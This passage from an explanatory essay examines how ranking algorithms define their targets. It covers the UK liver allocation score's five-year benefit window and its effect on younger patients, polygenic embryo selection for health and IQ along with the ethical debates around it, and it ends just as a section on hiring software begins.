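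NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports figures for 6,623 transplants up to September 2025. The score was used to allocate a little over a third of these livers, the roughly 2,400 that went to patients through named offers on the main list. The rest reached their recipients by other routes.

### Did fewer people die waiting?

Allen and colleagues built the two models from national registry data and tested them on held-out patient records. They simulated who would have received each liver under M1 (need) alone, M2 (utility) alone and the combined score, then compared waiting-list deaths and years of life with what had actually happened. The combined score performed best. The simulation could only estimate how long patients would have lived under a different allocation, so it gave a reason to try the scheme but could not prove that it would work.

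Allen and colleagues found that in the first two years of the new scheme, mortality on the waiting list was lower than before (p < 0.0001), survival from registration was better (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not worsen. But in 2018 the service began both to rank patients by benefit and to offer livers across the whole country, so a before-and-after comparison can't show which change helped.

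Later results are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10–11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12–14% before the scheme and 9–14% after it. The pandemic disrupted part of this period, and the service suspended named offers for over three months in 2020. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

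Critics have also questioned individual predictions. In a 2023 letter, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison called for more transparency. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, cites the letter in connection with an adjustment the service made after noticing an unintended effect on liver cancer patients. The groups asked whether the adjustment had worked.

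The service also updated the models' estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the weight of being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, although this had been a statistically significant predictor. Two committees had discussed the change beforehand, so the weights in the score partly reflect human judgement, even though the models began as a statistical exercise.

### What a five-year window leaves out

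Suppose that Lena, who is 30, and Martin, who is 62, both match a liver. Lena can expect to live for 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, a gain of 1.1 years. Martin can expect 1.8 years without one and 4.2 with one, a gain of 2.4, so he gets the offer. But over their whole lives, Lena might gain 30 years and Martin 12. The table adds invented figures for two periods between five years and a lifetime.

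| Years counted | Lena's gain | Martin's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Next 5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Next 10 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Next 20 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Whole life | 30 | 12 |

Lena could not rank first under the five-year rule even if her operation were certain to succeed. She already expects to live for 3.5 of the five years without a transplant, so the operation can add at most 1.5. Patients who would survive for a while without a transplant have low maximum scores, and many of them are young. Doubling the window to ten years would still not put Lena first.

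Several of the critics who wrote the 2023 letter examined this effect of age in a 2024 modelling study. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who were assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list. The researchers combined the records with synthetic data and compared the scores of younger and older patients. They measured severity by UKELD, a British score based on blood tests but not age.

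| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD, but the older group's typical score was almost twice as high. Five years is about 1,826 days, so a younger patient with the median prediction of 861 days could gain at most 965 days, well below the older group's median score. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely even though their disease was too mild for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill before an offer was likely. The American and Eurotransplant schemes favoured neither age group.

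In August 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. The service replied that it had to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. It can also point out that the scheme has made the death rate on the waiting list about the same at every age. But comparing death rates leaves out the time that young patients lose to illness during a long wait, even if they survive it.

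The patient groups say that the service chose five years because it lacked longer follow-up data when it designed the scheme. This apparently technical choice gives every day in the first five years a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 0, and later survival differs a good deal with age. *Liver Disease in Older Adults* cites five-year graft survival of 74.0% for recipients aged 65 and over and just over 75% for younger groups, but ten-year patient survival of 43.6% for elderly recipients and 67.6% for younger ones.

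There is still a case for a short window. A 30-year forecast relies on people who had their operations 30 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different, and a service might reasonably prefer an accurate estimate of part of the benefit to a poor estimate of all of it. But it could also extend the window to ten years, or give later years less weight to allow for the uncertainty. Even a perfect five-year forecast would put Martin ahead of Lena, so the choice of window needs its own justification, and the lack of long-term data is a weaker justification each year as more is collected.

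### Predicting what would have happened

Whether Martin would live for only 1.8 of the next five years without a transplant is a factual question, but it is hard to answer from hospital records. The school in the tutoring example had the same difficulty, because it needed a counterfactual outcome and its records held only actual ones. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls the error that results from this mismatch "target specification bias". It can occur even if every record is correct and the patients are representative.

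Tal's main example is a pneumonia model. In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team that wanted to help doctors decide which patients to admit to hospital. The target variable was death, which Caruana's neural network predicted well, with an AUC of 0.86. If you picked at random one patient who died and one who survived, the network would give the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time.

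Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, found that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors told the team the likely reason. They knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment kept many of them alive. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide admissions would have given asthma patients lower priority and withheld the care that had kept their death rate low.

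The doctors needed the risk of death if everyone received the same care, and someone has to choose that care. It could be ordinary care on a ward or rest at home, and a hospital that wants to know who gains from admission needs to compare the two. Tal argues that this choice involves fairness. In the United States, for example, doctors tend to diagnose skin cancer later in Black patients, so the fair comparison is with what a timely and equally reliable test would find.

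The Transplant Benefit Score avoids the crudest form of this mistake because it predicts survival with and without a transplant separately, but nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. M1 is fitted to data on time spent on the waiting list, and for most patients that time ends with a transplant. Of the adults who joined the list in 2023/24, 61% had a transplant within a year.

If doctors used to find livers quickly for young patients who were getting worse, the registry would not show how soon those patients would have died without a transplant, and most of the long waits on record would belong to young patients who were stable. M1 could then overestimate how long a very ill 30-year-old can wait, much as the pneumonia data made asthma look protective. Statisticians can correct for this only if the records contain whatever led the doctors to act.

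M2 could err in the other direction for older people, by overestimating their survival after a transplant. It was trained on patients whom surgeons considered fit for the operation, and the 70-year-olds among them may have been unusually robust. This matters less if the service applies M2 only to people who have passed a similar assessment.

In the Edinburgh study, nearly all of the difference between the age groups came from survival without a transplant, where the medians were 598 days apart, compared with 26 days after a transplant. The researchers suspected that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data had made the predictions less accurate. But some of the gap is probably real, because an older body may cope less well with the same degree of liver disease.

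### The most years or a fair share of them

Even if the service could predict whole lifetimes perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to aim for the largest total number of years. Lena would come first under that aim. She would also come first if the aim were to give everyone a fair share of life, because Martin has already lived 32 years more than she has.

The two aims can also conflict. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who did not.

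| Age | Life expectancy without a transplant | Life expectancy with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 7.64 years | 12.57 years | 4.93 years |
| 30–49 | 5.81 years | 12.24 years | 6.43 years |
| 50–69 | 4.81 years | 11.11 years | 6.30 years |
| 70 and over | 2.82 years | 6.49 years | 3.67 years |

On these figures, a service that maximised total years gained would choose an average 60-year-old over an average 25-year-old, while someone who cared about fair shares would choose the 25-year-old. A compromise would give more weight to each year gained by the younger patient, and the 25-year-old would come first if that weight were more than 1.28 times the older patient's. The weight can't be derived from hospital records or survival models, though researchers have asked the public for similar weights for kidney patients.

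The estimated gains are uncertain, partly because doctors chose who got a transplant, and those patients probably differed from the rest in other ways too. The calculation also uses "restricted" mean survival, which ignores survival beyond a fixed point, so it probably understates the gains of the youngest patients, though by less than a five-year window does.

The argument for fair shares is often called the "fair innings" argument. Someone who dies at 30 misses most of what people hope for from a life, while someone who is 62 has had a career and perhaps seen children grow up. Martin could reply that his next ten years matter as much to him as Lena's do to her, and that a public health service should not treat him as less deserving because of his age. A defender of the argument would say that the rule treats people equally over a whole life, because Martin would have had the same priority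 at 30. This may not console Martin, who didn't need a liver at that age. Better predictions would not settle whether fairness concerns people's whole lives or the claims they have now.

### Putting the sickest first

Many people would reject both aims and give the liver to whoever is closest to death. Most national schemes work roughly like this, according to the British Liver Trust. This rule is easy to understand, and doctors can predict death without a transplant better than survival after one. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* also mentions uncertainty about survival after a transplant as a reason outcomes have been difficult to include in allocation policy.

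The main objection to giving livers to the sickest patients first is that they may die soon after the operation, so the transplant adds little to their lives. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that such futile transplants can happen when a scheme sets no upper limit on severity. Ranking by benefit reduces this risk because patients with poor prospects after surgery get low scores. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* adds that ranking by benefit is closer to how doctors reason. In its American data, patients with liver cancer gained from transplants, but other patients were likely to gain more from the same livers because their own livers worked less well.

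Urgency can also matter to someone who only wants to maximise years of life, because more livers will arrive. If Lena can safely wait three months, the service could give this liver to Martin and the next one to her, and both would live. The score compares receiving this liver with never receiving one, but many patients would otherwise receive a later liver. This is a good argument for choosing Martin, but it fails if there is always another patient as urgent as Martin ahead of Lena in the queue. She would then wait until she was as ill as he is now, or too ill for surgery.

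Ranking by need would not necessarily help Lena either. M1 predicts 1.8 years for Martin and 3.5 for her, so ranking by M1 alone would also put him first. UKELD, which ignores age, would give them equal priority if their blood tests were similar. How need is measured therefore matters as much to younger patients as the choice between need and benefit.

Ranking patients by survival also leaves out their quality of life while they wait. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties and thirties. In its joint statement with the other groups, a patient who had a transplant at 39 describes waiting for more than three years and being too ill to work by the second. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned suicide in case life got any worse. The groups want the scheme to take quality of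 life into account, though they accept that comparing it across diseases is difficult. They also ask for more weight on years beyond the fifth.

Doctors have been able to correct some of this because they choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members. According to the service's policy, most centres give them to the patient with the greatest need. The country therefore allocates some livers by benefit and others mainly by need, so a patient who ranks low under one rule may have a chance under the other.

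The service has now reviewed the scheme. It consulted patients in early 2025 and presented draft recommendations at two webinars that September, as PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) announced. The draft proposed a score based on need, with quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It also proposed that the calculation no longer use age unadjusted, that patients be able to appeal, and that a tool be provided for calculating scores. In its response to the draft, *NLOS*, PSC Support supported these changes but complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place.

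In November 2025 statisticians were studying the likely effects of the recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). A month later Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the critical 2023 letter about implausible outputs, and Mumford heads the service's transplant statistics. In July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's website still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way it matches livers to patients.

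## Ranking embryos by predicted health and intelligence

The UK's liver scheme ranks people who are already ill and looks five years ahead, while several companies now rank embryos, which may not develop an illness for 60 years, if ever. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces more than one embryo, but clinics usually transfer only one at a time to the womb. They routinely check embryos for missing or extra chromosomes and for single-gene diseases. If several pass, an embryologist normally chooses by their appearance under a microscope. The companies offer to rank the embryos that pass by their genetic risk of common diseases, and some also predict height and intelligence.

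The early companies, Genomic Prediction and Orchid, refused to predict anything except disease, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In June 2025, the New York start-up Nucleus Genomics began accepting raw data from Genomic Prediction's test and predicting height, body mass index, eye colour, IQ and handedness. Its slogan is "Have your best baby". CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that the company also says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

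### How a polygenic score works

A fault in a single gene causes Huntington's disease, but in most common diseases thousands of small variations in DNA each change the risk very slightly. A polygenic score adds up these small effects. Researchers use DNA and medical records from several hundred thousand people to estimate how much each copy of a variant raises or lowers the chance of a disease. Everyone has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant. If three variants have estimated effects of 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05, an embryo with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Real scores often use far more variants, sometimes millions.

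A parent can't interpret a score of 0.30 on its own, so the company converts it into a risk. Suppose 10% of people get the disease, which makes the odds 1 to 9, and a score of 0.30 is twice as common among people who got it as among people who didn't. This embryo's odds are then 2 to 9, a risk of about 18%.

Many of these predictions are weak. *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy* (Widen, Lello and colleagues, 2022) reports the AUC of predictions for 20 diseases. On this measure, also used for the pneumonia model, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUC is 0.69 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.62 for coronary artery disease and 0.53 for major depression.

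Ranking a couple's embryos is also harder than ranking strangers, because the embryos are siblings. A genetic variant may be more common in prosperous families, whose children stay at school longer for reasons unrelated to the variant. A score for education will then partly measure family background, which doesn't differ between siblings. Emily Merchant of UC Davis reports that the latest score for education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated White Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. Companies can check for this problem by testing whether the sibling with the higher score does better.

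Even if a score passes this test, siblings vary less, which leaves less to select from. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the genetic variance between siblings is half of that between families. The typical spread is therefore about 71% as wide (√0.5).

Companies have started to publish sibling tests. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes the company's own tests for 17 diseases and concludes that screening can help most in families with a history of conditions such as diabetes or heart disease. In *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025) tested scores developed with data from 1.5 million people. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, co-wrote the paper. Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025)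 reports that Nucleus launched models for nine conditions in October 2025, including Alzheimer's disease, breast cancer, endometriosis and both main types of diabetes.

### Combining twenty diseases in one number

A couple with five embryos and scores for 20 diseases has 100 risks to compare, and probably no embryo is best on all of them. Widen and colleagues combined the risks into a health index:

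I = Σ l × (ρ − r)

For each disease, l is the number of years by which it shortens life on average, ρ is the lifetime risk in the general population, and r is the predicted risk for this person. If a disease shortens life by 6 years and an embryo's risk is 10 percentage points below average, that lower risk adds 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 years to the index. A risk above average subtracts years. The program does this for all 20 diseases and adds up the results.

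Some of the researchers had a commercial interest in the index. The paper lists Genomic Prediction among the authors' affiliations, and two of the researchers, Stephen Hsu and Laurent Tellier, helped found the company, which sells the Embryo Health Score.

The researchers tested the index on adults, because embryos have no medical records. They used 39,913 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, whose data they had not used to build the scores. The average age was 70. They divided these people into random groups, picked the person with the highest index from each, and compared the medical histories of those selected with everyone else's.

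People selected from groups of five had rates of heart attack, coronary artery disease and type 2 diabetes more than 40% lower than average. Fifteen of the 20 diseases were significantly less common among them, and none was more common. The researchers also measured the gain in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add years lost to early death and years lived with illness, weighted by severity. Compared with choosing at random, choosing the best of ten unrelated people gained roughly 4 DALYs, and choosing the best of five gained about 3.

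The researchers estimated these DALYs while most participants were still alive, by counting who had each disease and multiplying by its average burden. The gain of 4 DALYs comes from choosing among unrelated people. When the researchers chose between siblings in 21,539 pairs, many diseases still became less common, but the reductions were generally smaller. In 969 groups of three siblings, only high cholesterol and obesity fell by a statistically significant amount. If the scores worked equally well among siblings, the smaller genetic differences between them would reduce a gain of 4 DALYs to about 2.8.

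### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose Nadia and Omar have two embryos. Embryo A's risk of heart disease is 10 percentage points below average, and its risk of depression is 5 points above. Embryo B's risk of heart disease is 2 points above average, and its risk of depression is 7 points below. Suppose also that heart disease shortens life by 6 years and depression by 3.

- A scores 6 × 0.10 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.45.
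- B scores −6 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.07 = 0.09.

Embryo A ranks first on an index of lost years, but that index ignores how people feel while they live with a disease such as depression, which can start at 20 and recur for decades. To get a DALY weight, Widen and colleagues add a second term to l, giving l + q × Δy, where q is the severity of the disease between 0 and 1, and Δy is the number of years between its usual onset and death. If heart disease has a severity of 0.1 and lasts 10 years, its weight rises from 6 to 7. If depression has a severity of 0.3 and lasts 40 years, its weight rises from 3 to 15.

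- A now scores 7 × 0.10 − 15 × 0.05 = −0.05.
- B scores −7 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.07 = 0.91.

Embryo B ranks first, although the predicted risks have not changed. In this example, A ranks first whenever heart disease has the larger weight, and B ranks first whenever depression does.

Widen and colleagues used lost years of life to choose people and DALYs only to measure the gain. The people they chose did well on both measures, because many of the diseases tend to occur together. The two sets of weights would therefore probably rank many embryos similarly. Where the rankings differ, Nadia and Omar can't use the average gain of 4 DALYs to decide which set to follow.

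Severity weights come from people's judgements. The Global Burden of Disease study, the best-known source, describes two imaginary people in a sentence or two each and asks members of the public which one is healthier. The answers depend on the descriptions. Between the 2010 and 2013 versions, the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers revised the wording. The people judging a condition also usually don't have it.

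### What the index leaves out

Widen and colleagues call their choice of diseases "partly idiosyncratic". They took diseases for which good scores existed and prioritised those that most affect life expectancy across the population. Any disease they left out has a weight of zero. A painful condition that doesn't shorten life would get almost no weight even if they added it. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that seldom kills, is on their list of 20 but has no weight.

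They did check 11 diseases outside the index, including lung cancer, osteoporosis and bipolar disorder, and found no significant sign that a high index went with a higher risk of any of them. This is reassuring about side effects, but the index still doesn't lower an embryo's score for a high risk of lung cancer.

Adding diseases together can also count the same loss more than once. A man who is obese, develops high blood pressure and dies of a heart attack at 65 loses his remaining years only once, but the sum includes all three conditions. The researchers left out heart attack when they measured the results because it overlapped so much with coronary artery disease, but they kept it in the index they used to select people.

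Another choice is whether to adjust the ranking for sex. The average index differs between men and women, so ranking by the raw numbers would tend to favour embryos of one sex. Widen and colleagues also calculated a version that removes this difference. Someone who objects to sex selection has a reason to use that version, even though it does not simply maximise predicted years of life.

Widen and colleagues found that most links between their scores were weak, and that disease risks more often rose together than moved in opposite directions. This eases critics' worry that choosing against one disease would raise the risk of another because the same gene can affect both. But some risks did conflict, and people with a low genetic risk of type 1 diabetes tended to have a higher risk of depression and of inflammatory bowel disease. The index resolves such conflicts through its weights. Diabetes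 and asthma count for so much more than bowel disease that selection on the index reduced bowel disease much less than selection on the bowel disease score alone.

Similar links exist outside the 20 diseases. Genetic variants associated with more education also tend to go with a slightly higher risk of bipolar disorder. If the correlation between two scores is 0.2, choosing the embryo that scores highest of ten on the first raises the second by 0.2 × 1.54, or about 0.31 standard deviations, on average, and a couple who looked only at the first score would not notice.

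Widen and colleagues also point out that the weights reflect the current burden of disease, while a person born from one of these embryos might develop heart disease 40 to 70 years from now. Doctors may be able to cure some of the 20 diseases by then, and others may have become more common.

### How many IQ points?

In September 2026 Nucleus introduced a set of models called Vitruvian and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives the main figures from the company's technical document. The intelligence model uses about 7 million genetic variants. In the company's test on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry from UK Biobank, the model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families.

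The expected gain follows from three numbers:

gain = r × s × k

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ among siblings, which is the square root of the share of variation explained (√0.19 = 0.436). The term s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population and a correlation of about 0.5 between siblings, so s is 15 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 10.6 points. The term k is how far the highest of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, which is 1.54 for ten draws. The gain is therefore 0.436 × 10.6 × 1.54, or about 7.1 points.

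| Embryos | k | Highest score compared with the average embryo | Highest score compared with the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 points | 10.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 14.2 points |

Nucleus's own figures for ten embryos are about 7.2 points between the highest-scoring embryo and the average, and 14.3 between the highest and the lowest, so this calculation is almost certainly close to the company's. A couple would gain 14.3 points only if they would otherwise have chosen the embryo with the lowest score. Without the test, the clinic would have chosen by appearance, which probably has little to do with intelligence, so the couple could have expected an average embryo. The relevant gain is therefore about 7.2 points, half the advertised number.

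Many IVF patients have far fewer than ten healthy embryos, and many transfers fail. If the first embryo doesn't lead to a birth, the couple moves on to the second, with an expected gain of 4.6 points, and then to the third, with 3.0. These gains are also averages, and individual results vary a lot. The factor r already allows for the luck that usually contributes to a top score (the regressional form of Goodhart's law), but it can't be used to predict how any one child will turn out. On Nucleus's figures, the chosen embryo would have roughly a one in four chance of an IQ below the average for its siblings.

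The estimate has improved quickly. *Embryo selection* calculated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. It put the upper limit at 9 points for scores based on common variants, which could explain about a third of the variation in intelligence. Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics* reproduces a news article that contrasts the company's claim with older peer-reviewed modelling, which put the gain at about 2.5 points.

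Herasight, a competitor, makes claims of a similar size. Kirkegaard, who supports embryo selection, reports in *a new polygenic score for intelligence* that Herasight's score explains 16% of the variation in general cognitive ability and that its effect within families is about 90% of its effect between them. On these figures, the correlation within families is about 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the gain from ten embryos is 5.9 IQ points. Astral Codex Ten, whose author declares conflicts of interest, puts the gain from Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 points. It also reports that in 2025, before the Vitruvian models, Herasight called Nucleus's predictions misleading.

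Two companies got similar results with similar methods, which makes it more likely that the scores predict something real, but it is less certain what they predict. Large genetic studies can't give every participant a full intelligence test, and UK Biobank's main reasoning test has 13 questions and a two-minute limit. Its participants were also born decades ago and went to very different schools. Nobody has yet followed children born after this kind of selection to see how they do.

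A couple who want a child to be both healthy and intelligent also have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The table below uses the estimates above for ten embryos and treats the two scores as independent, because Widen and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between their health index and a reasoning test.

| The couple choose by | Expected IQ gain | Expected health gain |
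|---|---|---|
| Intelligence score only | 7.1 points | 0 DALYs |
| Health index only | 0 points | 2.8 DALYs |
| Both scores, equally weighted | 5.0 points | 2.0 DALYs |

A couple who switch from the first rule to the third lose about 2 IQ points and gain about 2 years of healthy life. Most people would probably consider this a good trade, but equal weights are only one possibility.

### Doctors and advertising regulators object

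In a December 2025 opinion, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility specialists, found too little evidence of safety and effectiveness for clinics to offer polygenic screening to patients, Radar Digital reports. The society also placed selection for traits such as intelligence and height outside the scope of reproductive medicine. A better model could resolve the first objection but not the second, which concerns what doctors should be trying to do.

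On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It concluded that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. It also questioned claims about height, eye colour, hair colour and disease risk. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

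The company's own figures support the ruling on IQ. With a correlation of 0.436, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ about 64% of the time. Among ten embryos, the one with the highest score would have the highest IQ only about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for one picked at random. Nucleus could fairly reply that parents can benefit without finding the very best embryo, and that an average gain of 7 points is worth having. This would be a good defence of the test, but not of an advertisement that promised to identify the embryo with the highest IQ.

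In Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, bioethicists Arthur Caplan and James Tabery object to the word "optimization" because the company doesn't change any embryo, and parents can choose only among those they already have. They also note that researchers have studied mostly people with Western European ancestry, so the predictions may not apply to other families. A couple of another background could pay the same price for a less accurate ranking.

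According to Simplify, no US federal rule prevents companies from selling the tests, while the United Kingdom bars selection for certain non-medical characteristics and India restricts some uses of embryo testing.

Public opinion on embryo screening depends on how researchers ask about it. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Asked in general terms, people favoured screening for disease over screening for traits like intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to pick one of two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Someone setting the weights by public preference would get different weights from the general question than from the concrete choice.

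### A duty to choose the best child

In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), the philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents have a moral reason to select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Suppose two of Nadia and Omar's embryos have identical predictions, except that one would probably develop severe asthma. Nearly everybody would choose the other, presumably because asthma makes life harder. A very poor memory also makes life harder, though it isn't a disease. Savulescu argues that if the effect on the child's life is what matters, parents should consider such traits too.

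This argument is difficult for people who accept the health index but reject selection for intelligence. A DALY counts depression partly because of how it feels to have it. Anyone who agrees with this needs to explain why a similar amount of unhappiness should not count when it has no medical name. One possible practical explanation is that doctors agree fairly well about which diseases are bad, and much less about which personalities or talents are good.

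Savulescu's principle concerns which life to start, and he does not claim that choosing the embryo with asthma would harm the child. That child could not have been born without asthma, because the other embryo would have become a different person. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Savulescu treats the principle as a reason that other reasons can outweigh, and he opposes forcing anyone to follow it.

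The main difficulty is that real embryos never differ only in their risk of one disease. Nadia and Omar have to compare whole lives, and how much each trait counts depends on which account of a good life they use. A hedonist might give intelligence little weight, because more intelligent people are only slightly happier on average. An objective list theorist who values knowledge might give it a lot. Savulescu can reply that some cases are clear on any theory, such as a high risk of severe schizophrenia with nothing to compensate for it. This seems right, but it supports avoiding a few bad outcomes more than ranking ten embryos from best to worst.

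A duty to select embryos could also be burdensome. IVF involves hormone injections and an operation to collect eggs, and it often costs thousands of dollars. If having the best child were all that mattered, couples who could easily conceive without IVF would have a reason to go through it for a few IQ points. Savulescu can reply that the burden on the woman outweighs such a small gain, but that reply would be weaker if the predicted gain were larger.

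### What disabled people say about the weights

Disability scholars have questioned whether the weights measure how good people's lives are. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that more than half of their interviewees with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders expected it to be poor. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that many physical disabilities make a person different but not, by themselves, worse off, and that much of the disadvantage comes from stairs, employers and other people's attitudes. If so, a weight of 0.215 for deafness partly measures how badly society treats deaf people, and a company that selects against deafness does nothing to change that treatment.

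Defenders of selection reply that people adapt to circumstances they would still rather avoid. Someone who has lost the use of their legs may be happy now and still want a cure. They add that parents choose for the world as it is and can't make it accessible before their child is born. Supporters of Barnes's view would answer that the same reasoning could favour selecting against any group that suffers prejudice. Most people would not want parents to select against dark skin, even if racism would make a dark-skinned child's life harder.

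The critique also concerns the message that selection sends. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch argued that parents who reject an embryo because of one predicted condition let a single trait stand for a whole person they know nothing else about. People who live with the condition may reasonably take this as a judgement about themselves. The usual answer is that nobody thinks women insult people with spina bifida by taking folic acid in pregnancy to prevent it. This comparison doesn't fully answer Asch, because folic acid protects a child the parents will have anyway, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another.

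The critique has more force for some conditions than for others. Many autistic people describe autism as a valuable form of difference, but few people would say that about heart attacks. Autism is among the conditions that parents can review in Nucleus's app, according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*. An index with one weight for autism would apply the same value judgement for every couple, although autistic people themselves disagree about how to value it.

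### Letting parents decide

If nobody can show which weights are correct, perhaps parents should choose their own. The legal scholar John Robertson defended a broad right of this kind in *Children of Choice* (1994). Parents will raise the child, and they have often seen a disease in their own family. A woman who nursed her father through Alzheimer's might weight it far more heavily than an index based on population averages would. People already trust parents to decide on schools, religion and where to live.

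Defenders of this view also use it to answer the charge of eugenics. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, mostly because officials judged them unfit to have children, whereas a couple comparing their own embryos coerces nobody. The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer nevertheless calls Nucleus and its rivals "new eugenics companies", Coast FM reports. Sadeghi rejects the comparison and says "best" means using science to reduce disease risk and, for interested parents, to predict something like height.

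The absence of force is an important difference, but it doesn't give parents full control over the target. The company decides which traits to show and which embryo ranks first. A couple who accept a ready-made health index also accept its weights, perhaps without seeing them. They can't choose well if they think they should expect a gain of 14.3 points. Companies could deal with much of this by publishing their weights and letting customers change them, though few couples in the middle of fertility treatment may want to decide how to weigh years of depression against a heart attack.

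Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", which parents violate if they shape a child so narrowly that the child can't later choose a different life. This is an objection to parents who select an embryo for athletic ability and then insist that the child pursue athletics. It is a much weaker objection to selecting for health or general intelligence, because both probably give a child more options.

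### Advantages that depend on what other people have

Parents who each choose sensibly may still gain little if they all select for the same trait. A tall boy, for example, may have an advantage in basketball, and perhaps in job interviews, because he is taller than his rivals. If every boy grew 5 cm taller, none would have a better chance of making the team. Economists call this kind of advantage a positional good because its value depends on a person's position relative to others.

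Intelligence is partly positional, meaning that some of its value depends on having more of it than others. If 1,000 pupils competed for 100 university places and embryo selection had given every one of them 7 extra IQ points, the same 100 would get in. Their IQ scores would not look higher for long either, because test publishers regularly adjust the scale so that the average is 100. A lower risk of heart disease, by contrast, is worth as much to a child when all the other children have it too.

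If other families select embryos, parents who would prefer not to may fear that their child will fall behind, and so pay for the test as well. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the start of life. Parents then pay for treatment and testing, but competition for university places remains as hard as before.

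Supporters of selection reply that intelligence is also valuable in ways that don't depend on rank. A more intelligent patient may find it easier to manage a complicated treatment, and a more intelligent researcher may discover a treatment that helps everyone. If the whole population gained 7 points, there might be more such discoveries. This is a strong reply to the claim that selection for intelligence is useless, but it doesn't show how much a parent should value a 7-point gain, because the benefit of outranking other children disappears as more families select.

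It also assumes that everyone takes part. D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that, for now, some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. A government could pay for the tests, which would make access fairer but also speed up the competition. It could instead allow selection against disease and forbid selection for height or intelligence, though couples with enough money could still have their embryos ranked abroad. Merchant worries more about changes in social institutions than about a genetic divide between users and non-users. Schools or employers might start to treat a polygenic score as a fact about a child's ability, even though the score can't predict most of the differences between siblings.

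## Defining a good employee in hiring software

Embryo-selection companies can train their models on intelligence tests, even if people disagree about what those tests measure. Companies that make hiring software have no such test for a good employee, so they have to choose what to predict. Their choice affects a lot of people, because more than 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank job applicants, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports.

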